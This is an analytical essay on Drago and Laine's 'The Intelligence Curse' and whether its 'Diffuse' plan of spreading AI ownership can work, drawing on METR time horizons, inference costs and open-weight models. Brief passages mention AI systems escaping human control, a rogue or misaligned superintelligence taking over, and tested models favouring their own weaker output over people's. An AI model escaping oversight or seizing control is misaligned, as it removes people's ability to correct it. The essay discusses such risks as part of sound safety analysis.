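# The "Diffuse" strategy in Drago and Laine's The Intelligence Curse, and whether it is feasible

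## The problem the essays describe and what "Diffuse" proposes

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025) is a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine about what happens to ordinary people once machines can do their work. Drago and Laine use the AI company OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They argue that when such systems produce most of a country's wealth, governments and companies lose their reason to invest in people. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. Their plan to counter it has three parts, called Avert, Diffuse and Democratize. Diffuse would spread AI capability, control and ownership among many people.

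The April 2025 series reworks two earlier posts. In "Capital, AGI, and human ambition", published on December 28, 2024, Laine disputed the common view that money will matter less after AGI. He argued that AI makes capital (data centres, software, the money that buys them) an increasingly general substitute for labour, which shifts power from people who live by their work to people who already own capital. Drago followed in January 2025 with "The Intelligence Curse", which gave the effect its name. He only sketched solutions, suggesting better governance and technology that keeps people economically relevant. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, replied that it was "really hard to think of any examples of such tech". Drago and Laine try to supply examples in the April series.

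Drago studied history and politics at Oxford and led work on AI governance and economics at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, according to *Luke Drago*, a profile by the research programme MATS. Laine left a machine learning PhD at Oxford and was lead author of a dataset that tests language models on knowledge of their own situation. Both men have also had a commercial stake in Diffuse, because they went into business after the essays to build on their ideas. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, with Laine as its chief technology officer, to build private AI models that people train on their own skills and control. The company has since joined Thinking Machines, a larger AI developer, where both now work.

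### Why institutions invest in people

The Intelligence Curse starts with "powerful actors", meaning states, corporations and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape other people's lives. Drago and Laine argue that these organizations look after people out of self-interest, for two reasons. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that relies on taxing its citizens gains when they earn more, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. A software company that depends on scarce programmers pays them well and offers perks such as laundry service.

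Earlier technology mostly left this bargain intact. A firm that bought laptops still needed analysts to use them. Labour-replacing AI would do nearly all paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than a person, so the firm would no longer need the analysts. Drago and Laine imagine a system in 2030 that works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Firms would first stop hiring junior staff, then cut jobs at progressively higher levels, including management. Without work for people to do, there would no longer be a return on educating them.

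Drago and Laine argue that customers' preference for humans may not protect jobs such as teaching. Parents may well go on preferring human teachers, but a state that earns nothing from educated adults has no financial reason to fund the schools that employ them. Drago and Laine also do not expect a universal basic income to replace lost wages by default, because much of the tax for it would have to come from the AI companies, and a state that levied it could fall behind a rival that did not.

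The Intelligence Curse also gives a rough test for whether the curse is setting in, based on where public revenue comes from. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If taxes on AI companies and their corporate customers came to make up a share similar to oil's in those two countries, Drago and Laine would say the curse was taking hold.

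Drago and Laine concede that an incentive does not guarantee an outcome. Their case that incentives win in the long run relies on a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. *Anarchy as Architect* argues that states can keep only those social structures that survive competition with other states. For example, bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small chariot-riding elite, but power spread out again once iron could arm a large part of the population. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a commenter objected that such economic pressures are weak and slow, and that people would more likely lose control through an AI-enabled coup, or AI propaganda or lobbying. The reply from the authors' side was that selection speeds up when change is fast, that its effects tend to appear suddenly in crises such as the world wars, and that rulers who can see what the incentives favour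 can act without waiting for selection. The commenter answered that all of this applies just as much to coups and propaganda, which seems correct. The reply shows that the curse could take effect quickly, but gives no reason to expect it before a coup or the effects of AI propaganda.

### The comparison with oil states

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, economists' term for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A state that gets most of its income from such resources, rather than from taxing its people, is called a rentier state. Drago and Laine blame much of the resource curse on incentives, because a government that sells oil needs a road from the well to the port but has little use for a productive, taxable population.

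The essays' most telling comparison comes from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who study welfare in oil states and were not writing about AI. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource rents between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 per head. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each from then on. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle East average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same years and remained above the sub-Saharan average of 89.

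If equal rents can lead to such unequal results, rents alone do not determine how a state treats its people. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, and build welfare states when they fear revolt. When rulers lack that fear, Eibl and Hertog expect the money to stay with a small clique. This supports Drago and Laine's view of the default incentive, but it also means that the outcome depends largely on whether people who no longer produce anything can still frighten or outvote those who govern them. Drago and Laine think that under an autocracy they could not. They argue that a state with advanced AI could spot nearly every serious threat, that cheap autonomous drones might make an uprising hopeless, and that a ruler who has bought the public off can always return to repression.

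A commenter in the LessWrong discussion rejected the comparison, writing that Norway and the Congo, which Drago and Laine also compare, differ in too many other ways to be useful, and that the textbook story "never comes close to proving that good institutions alone prevented the resource curse". A reply from the authors' side asked what the correct story was and quoted two works from 1997. In one, Terry Lynn Karl argues that the source of a state's revenue shapes the institutions it builds, so states that depend on the same export come to resemble one another. In the other, Miguel Centeno writes that war had pushed European states to tax their subjects and build administrations that could do it, whereas nineteenth-century Latin American governments mostly borrowed or sold commodities. Peru relied on guano, abolished other taxes and never modernized its finances. In Chile, nitrate and iodine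 supplied half of state revenue by 1900.

These works supply a mechanism, and Drago and Laine's side adds that Karl's argument has nearly 5,000 citations, but the works do not address the commenter's complaint that the country comparisons cannot isolate a cause. Karl also fits Drago and Laine's conclusion less neatly than they suggest. In the passage they quote, Eibl and Hertog place her in the tradition that expects oil-rich rulers to pacify their people with generous welfare, which is close to the opposite of neglect. Karl also makes an exception for states that built substantial institutions before the resource arrived. Drago and Laine report a similar result from Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that states with fairly high levels of democracy did not. Many of the rich democracies now adopting AI would seem to fall under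 the exception. A reader of Drago's January essay made the same point, arguing that it is harder to close a school that a generation expects to attend than never to build it.

Other readers of that essay questioned whether AI resembles oil. One argued that an oil well keeps its value even if its owner does nothing, while an AI developer has to keep spending or lose to a competitor, so no developer can simply collect rents. The same reader thought this would probably be worse for the average person. Another noted that helping people should become very cheap in so rich an economy, so a few generous owners might be enough. Drago and Laine expect the differences to make the problem worse than it is with oil. Petrostates need people to pump their oil, and eventually have a reason to develop their populations because it runs out, whereas AI keeps improving and, with robotics, could replace soldiers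 and officials too.

The comparison with oil states is best read as a reason to expect pressure on governments to neglect their citizens. We can't learn from it how far a well-built democracy would give way to that pressure.

### Avert, Diffuse, Democratize

The plan is based on the ways countries have escaped the resource curse. Norway did it by governing well. Its sovereign wealth fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen, but Norway was a stable democracy with a competent bureaucracy before it found oil, and few countries can build those quickly. The other way is to diversify the economy so that human work matters again, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. Democratize roughly corresponds to Norway's approach, and Diffuse to diversification.

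The Intelligence Curse argues that good institutions alone are not enough because the curse would already be at work while people were building them. Labour's share of income might be falling year by year, or a small group might seize power, before the reforms were in place. Even finished reforms would have to hold for decades against the incentives of everyone with power. A commenter on Drago's January essay argued more starkly that democracy itself rests on the economic and military relevance of large numbers of people. If that is right, votes cannot fully substitute for that relevance, and much of the plan depends on Diffuse.

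Making AI widely available, as Diffuse proposes, also makes it available to people who want to engineer a pandemic or attack a power grid. Fear of such attacks gives governments a reason to take control of AI, and Drago and Laine regard centralized control as the most likely trigger of the curse. Avert is meant to remove that reason. It would protect against such attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and using AI to rewrite insecure software, among other measures, and would support research on keeping AI systems under control. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (September 2025) also discusses the tension between centralized AI safety and democratization. Democratize covers campaign finance and anti-corruption law, faster courts and legislatures, and tools that tell politicians in detail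 what citizens want. It also covers preparing ways to share AI's proceeds, such as a public fund that owns stakes in automated companies.

### What Diffuse contains

Drago and Laine give Diffuse two aims. The first is to make people useful to institutions by building AI that increases what a person can do, so that states and firms keep investing in people out of self-interest. The second is to disperse power. They cite the personal computer as a precedent, arguing that if it had never become widespread, computing would have continued to strengthen large companies and bureaucracies. People stop being useful in this way once AI does just as well without them, but dispersed ownership could in principle last beyond that point.

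The strategy has two stages. In the near term, Drago and Laine want to lengthen the human-in-the-loop period, when people working with AI still produce more value than AI alone. They expect this period to last at least a few years. In the long term, as human labour loses its market value, people would keep their place in the economy by owning and directing AI, including agents that act on one person's judgement and earn that person an income. This second stage depends heavily on the first, because people are supposed to build up capital, data, experience and a share of the AI economy while their labour is still worth paying for.

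Much of the detail concerns where AI models run and who controls them, which takes a few technical terms to explain. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's output. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes vast computing power. Inference means running the trained model to produce an answer. It takes far less computing power than training, but has to be done for every request. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, such as one person's documents. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A local model runs on hardware its user owns or controls.

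The Intelligence Curse lists six local capabilities that Drago and Laine want people to have. The first is easy fine-tuning, which would let a person or small business put their own knowledge and taste into a model and sell more of what they are already good at. Another is decentralized robotics. Data for training robots is scarce, and if each factory task continues to need its own fine-tuning, they hope the technology will stay spread across many manufacturers instead of belonging to one company. They admit that one big algorithmic breakthrough could end this. A third is control of one's own data, which they argue matters because the right to give AI the necessary information will be scarce once AI can process anything cheaply. They suggest that people and small firms use open models instead of the big developers' services, keep valuable data off the public internet, and sell it only on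 terms that do not permanently give away their advantage.

Distributed training would let scattered groups pool their machines to train a model, as the company Prime Intellect is trying to do. Cheap AI, especially open-weight AI, is meant to keep individuals from being priced out. If a system that can mostly do a skilled job costs about $20,000 a year, a company will pay that to replace an employee, but few individuals could afford it to compete with the company. Open models put pressure on the large developers to lower such prices.

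The remaining item is local compute. Drago and Laine present "a GPU in every home", a GPU being the kind of chip that runs most AI models, as something "eventually we might hope for", just as computers that once cost a fortune are now in every pocket. They consider capable GPUs very expensive at present, so for now they propose better tools for groups that want to run their own clusters of machines, and confidential computing, which means renting hardware that hides the user's data from the operator and can prove which code is running. Showing that households cannot afford GPUs is therefore not enough to refute Diffuse. However, people who rent hardware still depend on its owner, because encryption can stop the owner of a data centre from reading a customer's data but not from raising the rent or ending the lease.

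## The first stage: keeping people useful while AI improves

Drago and Laine base the first stage on economists' distinction between complements and substitutes. Hammers and computers are mostly complements to labour, because they make workers more productive and so usually raise wages. AGI is by definition a substitute for labour. Drago and Laine urge developers to put more effort into complements. They split an agent into goals, awareness of its situation, planning, implementation and action, and argue that nobody has to combine all of these in one system. A product could automate most of the work and leave the goals, the context and occasional exceptions to a person.

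Drago and Laine want better interfaces for such products, and faster exchange between person and machine through augmented reality or, eventually, brain-computer interfaces that need no surgery. They model the future worker on a chief executive, who matters to a company even if others there are better at each of the executive's tasks. They also borrow from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much of the knowledge an economy runs on is local and unwritten, so no central planner can gather it. If AI can't gather it either, people who hold such knowledge will have something to sell.

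Drago and Laine value the human-in-the-loop period mainly because it would give people time to build up the assets that the second stage relies on. Without it, most of the AI economy would go to a few AI companies and their suppliers. A longer period also leaves more time for a political response. They fear that society could notice full automation and go through it within one election cycle, which they compare to Russia's "shock therapy", the abrupt economic transition that left a few oligarchs owning much of the country. To support this stage, they propose AI tutors for people changing jobs, new kinds of schools, and a ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on company boards.

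This plan has a weakness, which Drago and Laine partly concede. AI tools may raise the level of talent a person needs to compete and widen income gaps. Drago and Laine reply that even if only a small fraction of people remain economically relevant, states and companies will still invest in people to find the exceptional ones. That might keep good schools open, but it would not spread ownership, because a small fraction of people cannot build a broad stake in anything. Some people could remain in the loop for years after most no longer have a role in it.

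So the first stage needs enough time for large numbers of people to gain something lasting. It also needs those years to pass without a disaster that leads governments to take control of AI.

### How much time there is

Drago and Laine's first piece of evidence, in April 2025, was Cursor, a programming tool that leaves the human user in charge. They called it the fastest-growing AI startup and noted that many less successful competitors gave the user a smaller role. This shows what programmers wanted to buy when models could do little alone, but it is weaker evidence of what they will want later. Cursor has since moved into training models. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, and Willison (2026) quoted a statement from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 was the foundation for Composer 2. This helps Diffuse in one respect, because a tool maker could build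 on a model it didn't have to train from scratch, but it doesn't show whether the tool's users will stay necessary.

Their forecast came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's "time horizon" measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do by how long they take people. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs AI models on the same tasks and estimates how each model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, as Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The model itself may need only minutes. The 80% horizon is much shorter because it requires more reliability. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in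 *tdko's Shortform*.

Drago and Laine used the stricter measure, 80% reliability. They wrote that on the trend of early 2025, AI would take almost 7 years to reach one-month tasks and almost 9 to reach one-year tasks, or until roughly 2032 and 2034. They thought algorithmic breakthroughs would very likely bring these dates forward. But METR's tasks were clearly defined and needed little background knowledge. Drago and Laine expected AI to take longer to learn vague work that requires a lot of context, because it is hard to collect examples of such work or build a training environment that rewards doing it well.

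The trend has since become much steeper. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update of the measure, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. No slowdown is visible so far. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold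 a year.

The one-week figure is presumably METR's usual 50% horizon, so it does not directly test a forecast made at 80%. The 80% horizon seems to have grown more slowly. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% reliability but only 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about 14. For GPT-5 the ratio was between 5 and 6, although METR changed some of its tasks between the two estimates. If the ratio is still 14 and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, one-month tasks at 80% reliability would arrive in the second half of 2028, and one-year tasks about a year later. Drago and Laine's dates would then be about four years too late.

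This projection is rough, partly because METR's longest tasks are hard to time. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would move the projected dates by only about four months.

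Fithian gives a better reason for caution about extrapolating. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the AIs than tasks that take people 2 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 80% horizons of early 2025 were in this 2-to-30-minute range, so it would have been reasonable then to expect growth to slow down. But the 50% horizon is now far beyond that range and is growing faster than before.

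Drago and Laine's claim that AI struggles with vague work has held up better than the dates they gave. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to show. Drago and Laine gave a similar reason for AI's weakness at vague work.

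Results on freelance work are less favorable to Drago and Laine's argument. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. AI made this progress in 13 months, even though a professional standard is much vaguer than a software test. However, a freelancer usually gets a brief, which puts into writing some of the context that an employee picks up over months.

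The research group Epoch AI came closer to testing that kind of context by using tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. People who can tell better work from worse are therefore still useful in such an office, though it may need fewer of them.

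None of these tests compares a person working with AI against AI alone, which is how the human-in-the-loop period is defined. A model could fail Epoch's standard on its own and still let one employee do the work of five. The evidence therefore supports the view that the period has not ended in research work, but it doesn't show how many people are still in the loop.

The remaining gaps may also close faster because AI now contributes to AI research. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders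 cannot judge the estimate well.

Citing earlier work from Epoch, Drago and Laine hoped that profit might lead developers to put more of their limited computing power into selling AI for jobs it could already do, and less into research on replacing people completely. The estimate for Anthropic is evidence against relying on this. In The Intelligence Curse, they also expected robotics and a shortage of data to keep the transition gradual. METR's figure doesn't contradict that, since it covers only well-specified tasks.

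It is also unclear how much developers' choices about what to build can lengthen the period in which people remain useful. When Drago and Laine advised developers to resist the fashion for agents, they could point out that long tasks were among the things AI did worst. That argument is much weaker now that AI can do week-long tasks. Tools and agents also tend to run on the same models, so an improvement that helps a programmer usually helps the AI work without a programmer.

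Drago and Laine were broadly right about which abilities would remain scarce, but they expected nearly everything else to happen more slowly than it has. They counted on having "at least a few years", and about 20 months have already passed. People who are going to use AI to build up savings or a business probably have until the end of this decade, and less time if they work in jobs where a computer can check the result.

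### Safety as a precondition

A disaster could end the first stage before AI replaces anyone. Drago and Laine propose the defences in Avert as an alternative to restricting control of AI to a few people, which would give whoever was in charge control of both the economy and the direction of technology. One of their examples of such a restriction is a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI for a global body that could decide when anyone may train a model with more than a billion parameters, a threshold below the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Another is the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down the AI laboratories and start a national project.

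Drago and Laine think such plans are politically impossible today but could become possible after a catastrophe. They cite the historian Robert Higgs, who argued that governments tend to keep the powers they gain in a crisis. They expect centralization after a major attack in which AI clearly helped, or after an AI system causes or attempts mass killing by itself. Even a major attack might not bring centralization quickly, because it could take years to establish whether AI had played a part in, for example, an engineered pandemic. They expect little change after a malfunction or a small attack, and a rush to speed up domestic AI after a disaster that came from a rival country.

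A commenter on LessWrong found the whole sequence implausible. The commenter argued that some companies can already create military, chemical or biological threats, so AI that can do every job in the economy "must already be dangerously capable". The commenter expected such systems to escape human control, and had trouble worrying about employment in comparison. Laine replied "Exactly!" and pointed to the part of the plan that deals with dangerous AI. He agreed that job losses won't matter if misaligned superintelligence kills everyone in 2027. If it doesn't, he wrote, people could still face a coup, or governments that fight one another with AI and no longer need their citizens.

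Laine is right that both dangers deserve work, but his reply doesn't address a timing problem that the objection raises. Dangerous jobs are a small part of the economy, and AI will probably be able to do some of them well before it can do all the others, especially if they consist of the well-specified digital work at which it improves fastest. The defences therefore have to be ready some time before the human-in-the-loop period ends, and faster AI progress brings that deadline forward too.

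Drago and Laine also argue that spreading AI is protective, because a rogue system would have a harder time taking over a world full of capable AI. They make an exception for a system that could improve itself extremely quickly. A doubling of the pace at one company is far from that, but it makes the exception harder to ignore.

Their own company, Workshop Labs, had to decide in March 2026 how much caution this calls for. It had written code for fine-tuning Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and planned to publish it. The code was much faster than other open code for the purpose. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from the US government agency NIST, had found the model to be the most capable from China when it was released in November 2025. On the forum Hacker News, addiefoote8, who worked on the code, expected to publish it in "the coming week or two, pending safety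 evals". Drago said in the same discussion that the company was checking whether the release would give many more people access to dangerous biological capabilities, and that he expected it would not. There has been no public sign of a release since.

The company may have had other reasons for holding the code back, including its move to Thinking Machines, so the delay is not evidence that the check found a danger. The case shows how much Diffuse depends on the judgment of individual developers, since Workshop Labs chose to run the check and had a commercial interest in the result. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut a customer off, but nobody can take back code or weights that others have downloaded.

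Computer crime already provides some evidence of the effects of wide access to AI. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, so keeping all weights private would have stopped only some of the attacks. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, though not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

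That supports Drago and Laine's preference for defence over confinement, at least for attacks of this sort. But they worry most about old software, some of it controlling physical infrastructure, in organizations without much technical skill. These organizations are the least likely to follow good practice. By their reckoning, the attacks of autumn 2026 are too small to make governments centralize AI. An attack that shut down a power grid, and that investigators could clearly link to an open model, would be much closer to the event Drago and Laine fear.

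## The cost of compute and the advantage of large data centres

People can use AI to build up savings or a business only if they can afford to run it. Drago and Laine concede in The Intelligence Curse that home users face another disadvantage besides the price of GPUs. Providers make inference cheap by pooling requests from many users, which someone with one GPU at home cannot do. The essay spends at most a few sentences on each of its answers, which include shared clusters and confidential computing. Most of the evidence on whether these answers can work comes from people who were not responding to the essay.

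The cost matters most for the $20,000-a-year system that Drago and Laine worry about. An employer who pays a worker, say, $80,000 for a job the system can do would save $60,000 by switching. The displaced worker would need $20,000 to pay for the same system before earning anything, and would then be selling the same service as the former employer. When Drago and Laine wrote, OpenAI reportedly planned to charge up to $20,000 a month for its most advanced AI.

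They expect this problem to be temporary because inference prices are falling quickly. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) assume that prices fall ninefold each year, the slowest estimate they had. At that rate, the $20,000 system would cost about $2,200 after one year and $250 after two. The worker could then afford it, but the employer could spend the same $20,000 on something much better. Falling prices therefore help the worker only if the employer's better system doesn't attract all the customers.

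### What sharing a machine saves

Pooling matters so much because it spreads the price of a machine over more hours of use. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 and lasts four years. Excluding electricity, someone who uses it for one hour a day pays $6.85 per hour of use, while someone who uses it for twenty hours a day pays $0.34.

Batching, or processing several users' requests together, adds to this saving. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 35 GB and the memory delivers 700 GB a second, the chip can read them 20 times a second, so one user gets about 20 tokens a second. The chip can't start on that user's next token early, because each token depends on the one before. But it can use each read to produce a token for every user in the batch, so a batch of 32 could yield up to 640 tokens a second in total.

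| Use of the $10,000 machine | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One user, 1 hour a day | 20 | $95 |
| One user with one agent, 20 hours a day | 20 | $4.76 |
| One user with eight agents, 20 hours a day | 160 | $0.59 |
| 32 users at once, 20 hours a day | 640 | $0.15 |

For comparison, *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) lists a market price of $0.45 per million output tokens in August 2025 for Qwen3-32B, an open model about the size of the one in the example. Running such a model at home for an hour of chat a day would cost much more per token, but keeping eight agents busy all day might bring the cost close to the market price. Diffuse's second stage assumes that people will have agents working for them.

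The table shows the best case, because larger batches eventually run into limits on the chip's arithmetic and on the memory it needs for every user's conversation. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a guide to software for serving models, reports a heavy-load test on eight H200 GPUs that produced 486 tokens a second in total. Making more room in memory for the conversations raised this to 695, but requests still waited almost four minutes on average for their first token. Even so, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a batch of 64 on a newer data-centre GPU cut a small model's energy per query from 6,449 joules to 548.

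The largest open models are even harder to run at home. Kimi K2 Thinking, the Moonshot AI model that Workshop Labs wrote its training code for, has a trillion parameters. It uses only 32 billion of them for each token, but the computer needs access to all 594 GB of weights. Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, reported that the developer Awni Hannun ran it in November 2025 on two Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each, at about 15 tokens a second. A 3,500-token answer takes nearly four minutes at that speed. Willison (2026) reported that Daniel Isaac ran its successor, Kimi K2.5, on a single Mac with 128 GB of memory, at about 1.7 tokens a second.

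Companies that host such models get far more out of their hardware. Baseten's *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell* describes running the model on eight B200 GPUs at more than nine times the speed of the two Macs. Lambda tested the later Kimi K2.6 on an eight-GPU B200 machine, which produced 1,408 tokens a second in total while handling 32 requests at once. Each request received about 44 tokens a second, almost three times what Hannun got as the only user of the two Macs.

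Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights need about 1,400 GB of memory even at four bits per parameter. Hannun's two Macs have 1,024 GB between them, and a server with eight H200 GPUs has 1,128 GB. In less than nine months, Moonshot's best open model had become too large for either. Very few people own a machine that can hold K3, although anyone may download it.

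### Local models against data centres

Sean Goedecke, in *No, local models will not win*, argues that most inference will always happen in data centres, however good open models become. He was replying to people who expect inference to move to laptops and phones, not to Drago and Laine. His reasons include batching and more efficient hardware. For the same power, he says, a B200, a data-centre GPU, has about three times the computing speed of a gaming GPU and nearly four times the memory bandwidth. He estimates that running a model at home takes roughly 30 times the resources of running it in a data centre. Even a low-end home set-up costs as much as several years of a subscription, and he puts the electricity at $50 to $300 a month.

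Goedecke also doubts that people will want local models, because he thinks almost everyone uses the strongest model they can afford. In a year, a laptop might run something as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but by then its owner will find that model too weak, just as few people would now choose GPT-4. He expects exceptions among people who want full control or have unreliable internet, and says local models could win if governments banned AI data centres or if small models became good enough for everything.

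His argument counts heavily against a GPU in every home, at least as the main way to run AI. It counts much less against open models, because a data centre can run those too, or against Drago and Laine's shared clusters. Goedecke jokes that people who share a home machine with friends are "basically running your own crappy datacenter". But in the example above, 32 people sharing the machine would pay about $313 each over four years, and they would own it. Batching gives a group of that size much of the saving that a company with millions of customers gets. However, a group wanting to run Kimi K3 would need a far more expensive machine.

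Saad-Falcon and colleagues provide the best evidence that many tasks don't need such a large model. They tested more than 20 local models, each using at most 20 billion parameters per token, on about a million questions. Half were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. For the ChatGPT prompts, an AI judge counted an answer as a success if it was at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. The best single local model succeeded on 71.3% of all the questions, up from 23.2% for the best one of 2023. Choosing the most suitable local model for each question in hindsight raised the figure to 88.7%.

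They also simulated a day of 80.2 million queries, in which a program sent easy ones to small models on Macs and the rest to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. If the program chose correctly 80% of the time, the system used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending everything to the large model. Most of that saving came from using smaller models rather than local hardware. On the same model, data-centre chips delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt, without batching. Goedecke advises running small models in data centres as well, which on these figures would probably save even more.

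Local hardware has an advantage if people already own it. In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues estimate that Americans have 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with AI chips, which are idle most of the day. They want to use these machines to help the United States compete with China, and estimate that doing so would add 30–40% to the country's inference capacity. The purchase price in the example above hardly matters for a laptop that someone bought for other reasons. The owner pays for electricity and wear, and keeps their data at home.

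But this arrangement still sends the hardest work to a data centre. The local models failed on about 95% of the hardest reasoning problems, and they did worse in technical fields such as engineering than in creative ones. A freelancer competing with a company's AI will probably need help with difficult work more often than with the everyday questions common in chat logs. The main study also covered only single questions and answers, whereas agents work through many steps. In a small extra test of 245 multi-step tasks, the open model MiniMax-M2.5 ran on a Mac and scored within about two percentage points of its data-centre result, but it took around 11 times as long. That delay would matter a lot if an agent had to answer a customer, but little if it could work overnight.

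### Private models on rented machines

Drago and Laine's own company, Workshop Labs, worked on renting hardware without giving up control of the data. Its system, Silo, fine-tunes and runs personal models on rented GPUs with confidential computing. The hardware proves which code is running by measuring the software it has loaded and signing the result with a key built into the chip. The customer's own program checks that signature against the published code before it sends anything. Tinfoil (2026), which supplies such protected machines, confirms that Workshop Labs was building private training and inference on its service, and says customers can check the software against a public log that Tinfoil doesn't run.

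Workshop Labs says this protection adds less than 10% to running time, or 11 minutes on a two-hour run, and that each cluster serves dozens of users. If those figures are right, people can keep their data private and still save money by sharing hardware. Personal models could still be harder to batch, because requests can share a read of the weights only where the weights are the same. Developers can avoid much of this problem by leaving the base model unchanged and training a small add-on for each person.

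Training was the other large expense. Workshop Labs' training code, Trellis, is the release that the company held back for a safety check. According to addiefoote8, the team started from PrimeRL, an existing open training program, added support for Kimi K2 Thinking, and checked its version against Moonshot's own service. The original method of dividing work between GPUs suited Kimi badly, because the model consists largely of many separate "experts" and each token uses only a few of them. The team switched to a method that keeps different experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the ones it needs. This and other improvements raised training speed from 125 to 6,660 tokens a second on one machine with eight H200 GPUs. One pass through a million tokens of someone's documents, equivalent to several long books, would take two and a half minutes instead of more than two hours.

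According to addiefoote8, this made training cheaper per token than any service on the market, including Tinker, which belongs to the company Workshop Labs has since joined. The gain came entirely from software, which suggests that fine-tuning prices were high partly because the tools were poor. But Kimi K3 would not fit on that machine without further compression, so some of the saving may not carry over to the newest models.

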